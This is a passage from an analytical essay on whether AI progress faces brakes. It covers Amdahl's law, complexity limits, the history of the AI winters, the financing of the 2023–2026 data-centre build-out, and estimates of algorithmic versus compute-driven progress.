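Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 hours of the work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, so with the other 20 the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never be more than five times faster.

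| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Limit, however fast AI becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

At 80 per cent, making the AI ten times faster again raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Extending that faster AI to 95 per cent of the work raises it to almost 17. The size of the remaining human share therefore matters much more than the speed of the machines. Amdahl's law doesn't fix that share, and it gives engineers a strong reason to reduce it, because in the example the 20 hours that AI can't speed up were a fifth of the original project but are 71 per cent of the faster one.

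Lambert expects the best researchers' intuition and the time needed for experiments to be the last bottlenecks. Better models might overcome the first, but experiment time is harder to cut because training a large model takes time however clever its designer is. Researchers can sometimes learn the same thing from a smaller model, though.

A single fivefold speed-up would fit ten years of research into two, but it wouldn't be an explosion. Progress would stay at the faster pace unless the automated share kept growing or something else sped it up further.

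### Limits from computational complexity

Allen's brake concerns how hard a subject is for people to understand. Other sceptics mean computational complexity, which is how the number of steps a computer needs grows as a problem gets bigger. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. For every known method that always finds the exact answer, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of cities. A more intelligent machine using such a method could handle only a few more cities than a less intelligent one.

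Mathematicians have proved that some problems cannot be solved in fewer than a certain number of steps. For many others, including the travelling salesman problem, they only suspect that no fast method exists.

The writer Ramez Naam applied this kind of reasoning to the intelligence explosion in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. If a human team of ability 1 builds an AI of ability 2 in one period, it does 2² = 4 units of work. The AI can do twice as much in the same time, and 8 units is enough to design a mind of ability √8, or about 2.8, a gain of roughly 40 per cent. The next gain is 19 per cent, and the gains keep shrinking as ability approaches 4. At that level a machine can do 16 units of work in one period, exactly enough to design another machine of the same ability.

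Naam's arithmetic is right, but the square is only an analogy with problems in chemistry, and nobody has shown that designing minds follows such a rule. The levelling-off also depends on giving every generation the same time and hardware. If the hardware doubled with each generation, the same formula would let ability keep growing, and before long ability would also double with each generation. Naam's result is a version of the claim that ideas get harder to find, but he assumes the rate rather than measuring it.

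The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the fullest reply in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, arguing that these limits are rarely decisive in practice. Most of them apply to finding exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need to do. Researchers have found exact shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Naam used protein folding as an example of a problem that becomes unmanageable as it grows. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately without calculating the underlying physics exactly.

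Complexity theory also leaves out how fast a machine takes each step, and whether its owner can buy more machines. The same mathematical limits apply to people and computers, so those limits can't show that computers will stay near the human level. A small advantage can also have large effects. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94 per cent of single games, but about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

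Gwern's examples refute the argument that mathematics rules out an intelligence explosion. They don't show that one will happen, because approximate answers and extra hardware still take resources, and the resources needed to improve AI might grow faster than the benefits. Gwern accepts that intelligence has diminishing returns, but thinks they matter less than sceptics suppose. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and humans transformed the planet even though each extra neuron probably added less than the one before.

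### A faster method and a proven limit

In autumn 2026 an AI system found a faster way to multiply matrices and the limit on how fast any method can be. Matrix multiplication combines two square grids of numbers into a third, and it makes up most of the computation in training and running a language model.

The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns. In 1969, the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). Applying his method repeatedly to larger grids cut the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Later researchers brought it down to just above 2.37. Many hoped for an exponent of 2, the lowest possible, because the answer alone contains *n*² numbers.

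In early October, OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which one of its internal models had found. By the end of the month, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had written *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026), which sets out an explicit algorithm. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which rules out the hoped-for value of 2, along with a formalisation of the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, says the question has been central to its field for more than fifty years.

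The exponent determines how quickly the number of steps grows. When the grids double in width, the school method needs 8 times as many steps and Strassen's needs 7 times as many. The best method known before October needed about 5.2 times as many, and the new one needs about 4.8. An exponent of 2 would have meant 4 times as many.

The October result counts against the view that growing difficulty must slow progress. The AI system lowered the exponent by 0.12, whereas more than three decades of human work had lowered it by only about 0.005 from the 1990 record of about 2.376. Until then, the field had looked like a perfect example of the complexity brake. The result also makes one of Lambert's 2025 arguments out of date. He had taken the lack of discoveries by AI as a sign that models were improving only at tasks people already knew how to do. But he could fairly reply that a mathematical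 proof has one clear goal and can be checked by others, which makes it much easier to automate than the messy work of training a good model.

The November proof supports the sceptics' case, since it establishes a limit that no amount of money or intelligence can change, but it is unclear how much that limit matters for AI. The exponent describes how the work grows for very large grids and leaves out the constant factors that Gwern stresses. The record methods before 2026 were faster only on grids too large for any real computer. Engineers can also make AI cheaper in ways that the theorem doesn't restrict, by using less precise numbers, designing models that need fewer multiplications, or building faster chips.

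## The AI winters, when funding was cut

Hard problems can also slow research indirectly, when the people paying for it lose patience. Wikipedia's *AI winter* lists two major winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, and smaller episodes going back to 1966. Technical failure caused some of the funding cuts, and in those cases the shortage of money and the difficulty of the work were one obstacle. The Vietnam War, the federal deficit and cheaper computers caused other cuts.

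### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated simple, carefully chosen Russian sentences into English. The American government wanted to read Soviet science, so the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation funded machine translation research for about a decade. The goal was to produce English indistinguishable from an American scientist's writing.

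By 1964 the three agencies wanted independent advice, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), prints the output of four systems that had translated the same article on space biology. One system translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and another translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". A third printed "onion/bow" because Russian has one word for both and the program couldn't resolve the ambiguity.

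To choose correctly, a program would need information that people send onion seeds into space to study radiation, and that bows play no part in this research. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, called this a "semantic barrier" and thought that machines would have to understand a text before they could translate it well. In one test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21 per cent slower and understood 29 per cent less than readers of human translations. Georgetown tried having people correct the output, but this cost more than ordinary translation.

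ALPAC put federal spending on machine translation at $19.8 million. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks American research received only $12–13 million of this, because much of the Air Force's share went on computer equipment. He concludes that ALPAC's report ended substantial American funding of the field for about twenty years.

The committee's case rested on the supply of human translators as well as the difficulty of machine translation. About 500 translators were looking for work through the federal employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time one. The committee wrote that it might have taken a different view if there had been a pressing need. Some funders had already left before the report appeared. Georgetown received nothing after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964.

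Research continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975, and it made progress in Europe and Japan. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, proposed spending $2.5–3 million a year on using computers to study language, more than the government had spent on machine translation in an average year. He wanted the money spent on understanding the obstacle rather than on products that it made impossible.

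### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of the country's university science, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI. He had never worked in the field and spent two months on the survey. The council published it with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973).

Lighthill approved of automating particular tasks and of using computers to model the brain. He objected to the work in between, mostly on robots, which was supposed to unite the two in a general science of intelligence. His main technical argument was that the number of possibilities a program must consider grows very rapidly with the size of the problem, which he called the "combinatorial explosion".

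Suppose a robot can choose among 10 actions at each step. It has 100 possible plans for two steps and 10 billion for ten steps. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further ahead in the same time, and at the pace of Moore's law that speedup would take 20 years. Lighthill noted that programs worked only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the task, which let the machine skip most of the possibilities. He considered this a serious setback to the more ambitious hopes for AI.

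Lighthill's argument is sound for programs that search blindly. But he assumed that people would always have to supply the knowledge, and language models now acquire it from text. He also thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach". The optimists' predictions were no better. Respected scientists wrote to tell him that an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s.

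Historians disagree about whether his argument caused the cuts. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* states that the council commissioned the survey to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the leading British centre. But the American AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the survey was meant to help the council decide on requests for money. If the first account is right, the council already wanted to withdraw the money, and the combinatorial explosion gave it a reason. Either way, the introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a loss of confidence among British academics that lasted almost a decade. A review in 1982 then led to new funding through the government's Alvey programme.

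### Stricter rules in the United States

According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, provided most of the support for AI in the United States from the 1960s through the 1990s. In the early years, the agency asked for little in return. Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

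The Vietnam War changed this. In 1970 Congress passed the Mansfield amendment, which barred the Defense Department from doing basic research. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history based on DARPA's records and interviews with its staff, attribute the amendment to a belief that the department was out of control. Congress repealed it a year later, but the department kept its stricter policies.

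Under political pressure, George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, demanded milestones and practical uses from every project. Technical difficulty determined which projects failed to meet these stricter requirements. Heilmeier drastically cut speech research when it missed its targets. Basic research fell from about 60 per cent of the computing office's budget to about 40 per cent, while the total stagnated.

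The field grew despite the cuts. According to Communications of the ACM, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. By this account, the cuts hurt a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs that made the 1970s look like a winter. Membership measures interest rather than money, so the figures can't show that those laboratories had enough funding, but they do show that a field can grow while its elite laboratories face cuts.

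### The boom in expert systems

Researchers had learned from the 1970s that programs needed knowledge, and in the 1980s they sold programs built around it. These programs, called expert systems, applied rules that their builders had collected by interviewing human specialists. The most famous, XCON, worked out which parts Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) needed for each computer order. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

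Investors rushed in, and one researcher recalled about one new company appearing each week. Two firms that grew out of MIT sold expensive workstations with special processors for Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers preferred.

Governments joined in because they feared Japan, whose Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three AI companies, campaigned for massive public investment to stop Japan overtaking the United States. DARPA responded with Strategic Computing, which spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993 in pursuit of machine intelligence.

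In 1984, Yale professor Drew McDermott told a conference what could go wrong within five years. Military vehicles would fail to drive themselves, Japan would give up, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to get money. He said this scenario was unlikely and that some people called it the "AI Winter".

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could by then run Lisp well at a much lower price, not because AI had become harder. Faster chips, which were supposed to help AI, thus destroyed the AI industry's own hardware business.

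Expert systems failed for a different reason. Firms bought them to replace scarce experts, but needed AI specialists, who were also scarce, to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost about $12 million a year, far less than the savings DEC reported. But few companies were large enough to repeat this, and the shortage of specialists had pushed up wages. Relational databases also came out of research laboratories at about this time, and companies such as Oracle grew rich selling them because customers could use them for almost any kind of business data.

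Japan wound up the main Fifth Generation project in 1992, without the commercial triumph that Feigenbaum had feared.

### How Strategic Computing lost its AI

Strategic Computing was supposed to give the armed forces a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help run naval battles. Some of this worked. By 1987 a program in Hawaii could do a job in ninety minutes that took the Pacific Fleet's staff about fifteen hours.

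Roland and Shiman record two cuts to AI funding. The first came in 1986, after Congress reduced military research and passed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. DARPA's directors also preferred other projects, such as anti-tank weapons and a plane that could fly into the stratosphere. None of these decisions depended on whether AI was making progress.

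The second cut came under Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987. He thought that existing AI methods would not scale up to larger problems, which was close to Lighthill's complaint fifteen years earlier. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which can be reached, but not by adding more rowers.

| Budget | Before the change | After the change |
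|---|---|---|
| All DARPA computing research, 1986 | $244.5 million (January) | $169.4 million (July) |
| Strategic Computing as a whole | $102.3 million (1987) | $132 million (1988) |
| AI and robotics | $47 million (1987) | under $31 million (1989) |
| Expert systems alone | $5.2 million (1988) | $3 million (1990) |

Strategic Computing received its largest budget ever in 1988, while AI was losing a third of its funding. Schwartz favoured computers with many processors working at once, which were improving quickly. DARPA still had the money to fund AI, but cut its funding because another technology offered a better return.

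Carnegie Mellon's researchers disputed his judgement. They showed him measurements of three years' progress in speech recognition, navigation and language, and he replied that he saw no new ideas. He ended the self-driving vehicle project but gave more money to speech recognition and to NavLab, Carnegie Mellon's own robot vehicle. Later work on self-driving cars built on NavLab. He also started funding research on neural networks, the approach behind today's language models.

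Researchers elsewhere kept working on neural networks too, often under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", much as McDermott had predicted. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* argues that the loss of faith in the old methods made room for new ones. The winter may therefore have helped AI in the long run, although nobody can know what the researchers who left would have found.

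### Could it happen again?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the old pattern no longer holds because private investors now pay for AI and its products earn money. Their description of the old pattern fits machine translation and the cuts of the 1970s much better than it fits the 1980s. Public money helped inflate the 1980s boom, and DARPA had funded the programming language used for XCON. But the market failed even though private investors backed the start-ups, ordinary companies bought the software, and the best-known product saved its owner a lot of money.

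Their case is stronger on revenue and ease of use. Even after adjusting for inflation, ChatGPT's revenue in 2024 was greater than the extra money that Strategic Computing spent in ten years. People can also use ChatGPT without first interviewing experts or writing rules, a requirement that ruined most expert-system companies. A return to the 1990s, when AI had few paying customers, is therefore unlikely.

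Progress could slow without that, however. Customers pay for existing models, while investors fund the development of better ones in the hope of future profits. If each new model cost much more and customers would pay only slightly more for it, a company could stop developing new models and still make money from the old ones. DEC was still running XCON while the market around it was failing.

Private investors are also not clearly more patient than government funders. The 1986 cuts removed nearly a third of DARPA's computing budget in about six months, even though they required an act of Congress. An investor can decline to join the next funding round without anyone's approval. No single official can now cut funding as Heilmeier did, but investors see the same results, so a disappointing model could discourage many of them at once.

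The claims that AI won't run short of money and that technical difficulty won't stop progress are not independent. Chip makers raised their research spending for decades because customers bought each improvement. Machine translation lost its funding because the improvements were too small to be useful and human translators were available. If progress in AI became much harder, it would need more money just when money was hardest to raise.

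A new winter could also do more damage than the last one. In the 1990s chips kept improving because people bought computers for reasons other than AI, and when researchers returned to neural networks in the 2010s they had far more computing power. AI is now one of the main reasons for buying the most advanced chips, so a collapse in AI spending would probably slow improvements in chips as well.

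## The data-centre build-out since 2023

Technology companies now spend more on AI in a week than the American government spent on Strategic Computing in ten years. Most of the money goes into data centres, which are large buildings full of chips that train AI models and run them for customers. This build-out is by far the largest test so far of the claim that AI won't run short of money.

Capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power supply) by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, totalled about $410 billion in 2025. In February 2026 the four companies planned to spend about $650 billion that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). By October their plans had grown to about $740 billion, with Amazon planning about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion,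 Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* cites a *Financial Times* count of $1.1 trillion spent by the four since 2023.

The four companies lost more than $660 billion in market value after announcing their February plans, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported. An analyst named Luria told Fortune (2026) that shareholders' attitude was "you're investing all our money". The companies then increased their planned spending anyway, which they could do because a fall in the share price takes no cash from a company that pays for its investments out of its own earnings.

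Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* that Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning their capital expenditure exceeds the cash their businesses bring in. Both can still report large profits because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years, its profit falls by only $10 billion in the first year, but it may pay the full $60 billion that year. It must cover any shortfall from savings or by borrowing. Oracle, a smaller cloud company, was the first to have negative free cash flow and expects it to turn positive again in 2028.

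### Leases and other commitments

Capital expenditure figures leave out what the companies have committed to spend later. In October 2026 Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of such commitments at the four companies and Oracle. Stanciuc puts Alphabet's share at over $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier, and Meta's at over $800 billion.

About $1.3 trillion of the total is rent on leases that have not yet begun. Typically, a developer borrows money to build a data centre, and a technology company agrees to rent it for many years, in some cases 30. The developer's lenders lend because they trust the tenant to pay. Under American accounting rules, the tenant records the lease as a debt only once it can use the building, so a company can owe decades of rent that isn't yet on its balance sheet. Morgan Stanley found that seven large companies, including the chip maker Nvidia,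 had roughly $3 trillion of commitments off their balance sheets, in addition to $770 billion of debts and leases recorded on them, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

The other $1.9 trillion in Bloomberg's count consists of orders for equipment, energy, construction and other things. Some of it is unrelated to data centres, such as Meta's consumer hardware and Amazon's payments for films and other content, but IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) notes that the count leaves out existing leases and debts. At the 2026 rate of spending, $1.9 trillion would last about two and a half years.

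These contracts make a sudden stop harder than it was when DARPA cut its computing budget in 1986, but they don't guarantee that progress will continue. A tenant with a 30-year data-centre lease must keep paying rent, but the chips inside become outdated within several years, and the lease doesn't require the tenant to replace them.

### How a loss of confidence would spread

The largest companies borrow mainly by selling bonds. SentiSense's *Big Tech's $3 Trillion Hidden AI Commitments Spotlight Investment Surge* puts their sales of highly rated bonds at $194 billion in the first half of 2026 and forecasts about $250 billion for the year, roughly a third of their capital expenditure. Oracle also plans to have suppliers finance some equipment and customers pay in advance. In August Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with investment firms including Apollo, BlackRock and Blackstone, which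 aim to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for data centres and chips.

Nvidia is also a large investor in its own customers. It has backed nearly a third of the AI start-ups founded since 2023 that reached a value of $1 billion, according to figures in IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure*. Nvidia might invest $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends the money renting computers from a cloud company, which then buys $10 billion of Nvidia's chips. The laboratory can use the chips, but Nvidia has paid for part of the demand for its own product, so its sales are a poor guide to how much other people will pay for AI.

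AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic are the weak point in this system, because they have promised to buy far more compute than they can pay for without new investors. TweakTown relays a report that the build-out's success depends on whether they can keep raising money. If confidence fell, the damage could spread in this order:

1. Investors refuse to fund a laboratory on the terms it needs.
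2. The laboratory delays or cancels compute that it has ordered from a cloud company.
3. The cloud company still owes rent and interest, so it orders fewer new chips.
4. Nvidia earns less and has less to invest in laboratories, while lenders who have seen the cancellations charge everyone more.

A crash could also start with the lenders. A laboratory's development of new models would probably suffer first. The chips already in data centres would still work, and a laboratory that survived might be able to rent them cheaply. A crash would therefore do more to stop the growth of compute than to reduce the existing supply.

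There is no sign yet that the sequence has begun. Google, Amazon and Microsoft report strong growth in their cloud businesses, and they keep adding to their investment despite a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of it may never pay off. Money has not run short so far, and we can use simple arithmetic to check whether funding can keep growing at the present rate.

### Why 80 per cent growth must end

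From $410 billion to $740 billion is a rise of about 80 per cent in one year. The United States produces roughly $32 trillion of goods and services a year. If the four companies kept raising their spending at the same rate, it would develop as follows:

| Year | Capital expenditure | Share of present US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.74 trillion | 2% |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 7% |
| 2030 | $7.8 trillion | 24% |
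| 2032 | $25 trillion | 79% |
| 2033 | $45 trillion | 142% |

Spending would pass present US output in about six and a half years. If that output also grew by 5 per cent a year, this would take only about six months longer. The companies build abroad too, but using world output for the comparison would add only a little over two years.

Long before then, the companies would run out of earnings, lenders or electricians. The slowdown may be near. Goldman Sachs expects spending of about $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to SentiSense, which would be growth of 60 per cent. Spending could keep growing like that for many more years only if the economy grew much larger, and AI would have to produce that economic growth first.

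Even if spending stopped growing and the four companies held it at $740 billion a year, they would keep adding more and better chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 30 per cent more computing power for training each year. The compute that companies buy each year would therefore still grow by about 30 per cent, compared with more than 130 per cent when spending grows at 80 per cent.

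### Epoch AI's limits on training

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI asked a narrower question, which was whether physical limits would stop the growth of the largest training runs before 2030. The compute used in such runs had been growing about fourfold a year. On that trend, a run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow:

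| Limit | Largest training run possible by 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electricity at a single site | 500 to 15,000 times |
| Electricity across a network of American sites | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chip manufacturing | 5,000 to 300,000 times |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays within the computation | 150,000 to 5 million times |

The last limit is that some steps in training have to wait for others to finish, so beyond a certain point more chips don't make a run faster.

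Epoch AI estimated the electricity needed for a training run in 2030 by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, a run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States used about 20 gigawatts on average at the time of the estimate.

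Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size was probably feasible, and that the first limit would be electricity and the second chip manufacturing. It left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Companies have since spent that much. The shortage of memory, one of several that Epoch AI identified in chip manufacturing, has also become serious. TweakTown reports that memory supply and rising component costs threaten the sales and profits of even Apple, which has largely stayed out of the AI race.

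Anthropic's training runs, at least, have not followed the trend. A model on trend in late 2026 would have taken about 10²⁷ operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶, and that many took far fewer (quoted in 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). 10²⁶ operations is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model more than three years older.

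The limits Epoch AI described are still mostly untested. Anthropic found ways to make better models without one enormous training run, so it didn't face a shortage of the electricity or chips that such a run would need. The build-out may therefore matter less than its cost suggests.

### Better algorithms or more compute?

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reaches nearly that conclusion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his figures as part of a discussion of limits that companies could set on their own progress. He writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years, but he also describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

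AI progress can come from better algorithms and still depend partly on the data-centre build-out, because researchers need compute for the experiments they use to compare algorithms, as well as for final training runs. A company could keep its training runs the same size for years while its experiments used more and more hardware.

Nobody has a precise figure for how fast algorithms improve. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about three a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the factor at about six. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* found estimates from 1.1 to 300. They vary mainly because companies seldom publish how much compute they used and because old tests become too easy to compare new models. The reviewer's best guess was ten, with an 80 per cent chance that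 the true factor is between two and fifty. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of all AI progress.

All these numbers are based on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute are separate sources of progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the change of basic design described below, made training about 8 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted about 22 times. Both figures are far below the total factor of 22,000 behind the estimate that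 Yudkowsky and Soares cite.

The researchers then trained models of different sizes to see whether the savings grew. They didn't for most improvements, but they did for the transformer, the design that nearly all language models have used since Google researchers introduced it in 2017. It was 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design it replaced, at the lower of two performance levels and 29 times as efficient at the higher, which takes more compute to reach. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the much larger models of 2023 and arrived at a total gain of 3,360 times. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data for another 3.7, and everything else for only about 2.6.

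If this is right, much of what looks like steady discovery comes from using two discoveries at ever larger scale. If companies had stopped adding compute in 2017, they would have had the transformer but missed most of its benefit.

However, the extrapolation is very long, since the largest of these experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations and the models of 2023 used about 100,000 times as many. The Epoch AI reviewer calls the extrapolation heroic and says the experiments leave out improvements in training data and in the later stages of training. He also notes that AI systems improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, an improvement that larger scale can't explain.

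Better data may explain most of the progress in pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly available model designs and collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or a little under twofold a year, which is much slower than most estimates for large models. That fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that small models gain less. Patel and Han also think the main value of new designs was to make very large training runs possible, since older designs tended to fail at that size.

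Barnett's study seems at first to suggest the opposite. He listed 36 improvements that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from China, and estimated the compute used to develop each one from the paper that introduced it. He found that if the law had allowed nobody more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, researchers could still have developed about half of the improvements. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight older chips.

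But Barnett counted discoveries, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured their value. The transformer took little compute to invent, but its full value appeared only with enormous amounts of compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers could probably keep making discoveries, but they would lose the extra benefit that discoveries bring at larger scale.

The compute used for each discovery has also grown, by a factor of about two and a half a year, excluding discoveries that needed almost none. Barnett acknowledges that his figures are too low, because papers rarely report failed experiments or later tests of whether an idea works in a large model.

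Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks that holding compute fixed would slow progress less than these findings suggest. Gundlach and colleagues compared algorithms across a decade in which compute grew enormously. Davidson expects that companies compare this year's algorithms with last year's, and compute grows much less in one year. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company uses three times as much compute for its 2026 model as for its 2025 model and finds that its new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. At the smaller 2025 scale, the new algorithms are still 2.5 times as efficient, so most of the gain would remain without extra compute.

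The gap between those two rates compounds, though. If efficiency grew 3.3 times a year, algorithms would be about 390 times as efficient after five years. At 2.5 times a year they would be about 100 times as efficient, which would still be very fast progress. AI companies have not published the data needed to check whether the real rates are close to these, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

AI companies have begun to release some information. In November 2026 OpenAI published results showing how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predicted code from its own files. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The results don't show how much of this acceleration came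 from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs.

### What slower growth in compute would do

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) projected how AI ability would change if compute grew more slowly. They measure ability by METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI agent can complete half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months and the compute that companies used for research grew exponentially.

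Their model has two parts. Ability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, *A*. Efficiency in turn improves through experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*:

rate of improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much running more experiments helps. When *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows steadily too, at λ/β times that rate. Since both sources of ability then depend on compute, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

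If compute stops growing, then in the simple case where β equals 1, the same experiments add the same amount of efficiency every year. Efficiency rises from 1 to 2, then to 3 and then to 4, so its growth rate falls from 100 per cent to 50 per cent to 33 per cent. Progress continues without accelerating, as it does in most technologies.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. An AI agent that succeeds at a month's work 50% of the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. OpenAI made that forecast before the spending increases of 2026, so the slowdown may come later than the model assumes.

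The model's main weakness is that it assumes part of its conclusion. It treats experiments, not researchers, as the limit on progress, so AI systems that did researchers' work could not speed progress up. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and in an appendix they add researchers to the equation. Progress can then continue on fixed hardware for as long as the supply of research labour keeps growing. They also tested whether ability rises steadily with compute in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It mostly did, with some levelling off among the largest models that they don't regard as decisive.

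Anthropic's figures don't contradict this model, which concerns all the compute used for research. The build-out has kept that total growing even though individual training runs stayed fairly small. A proper test would need a laboratory that had to keep improving its AI systems while its total compute was restricted.

### Chinese laboratories with fewer chips

American export controls restrict which AI chips Chinese laboratories can buy. Even so, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before answering, and an Epoch AI reviewer notes that DeepSeek used less training compute to do so. This suggests that progress does not depend on compute alone.

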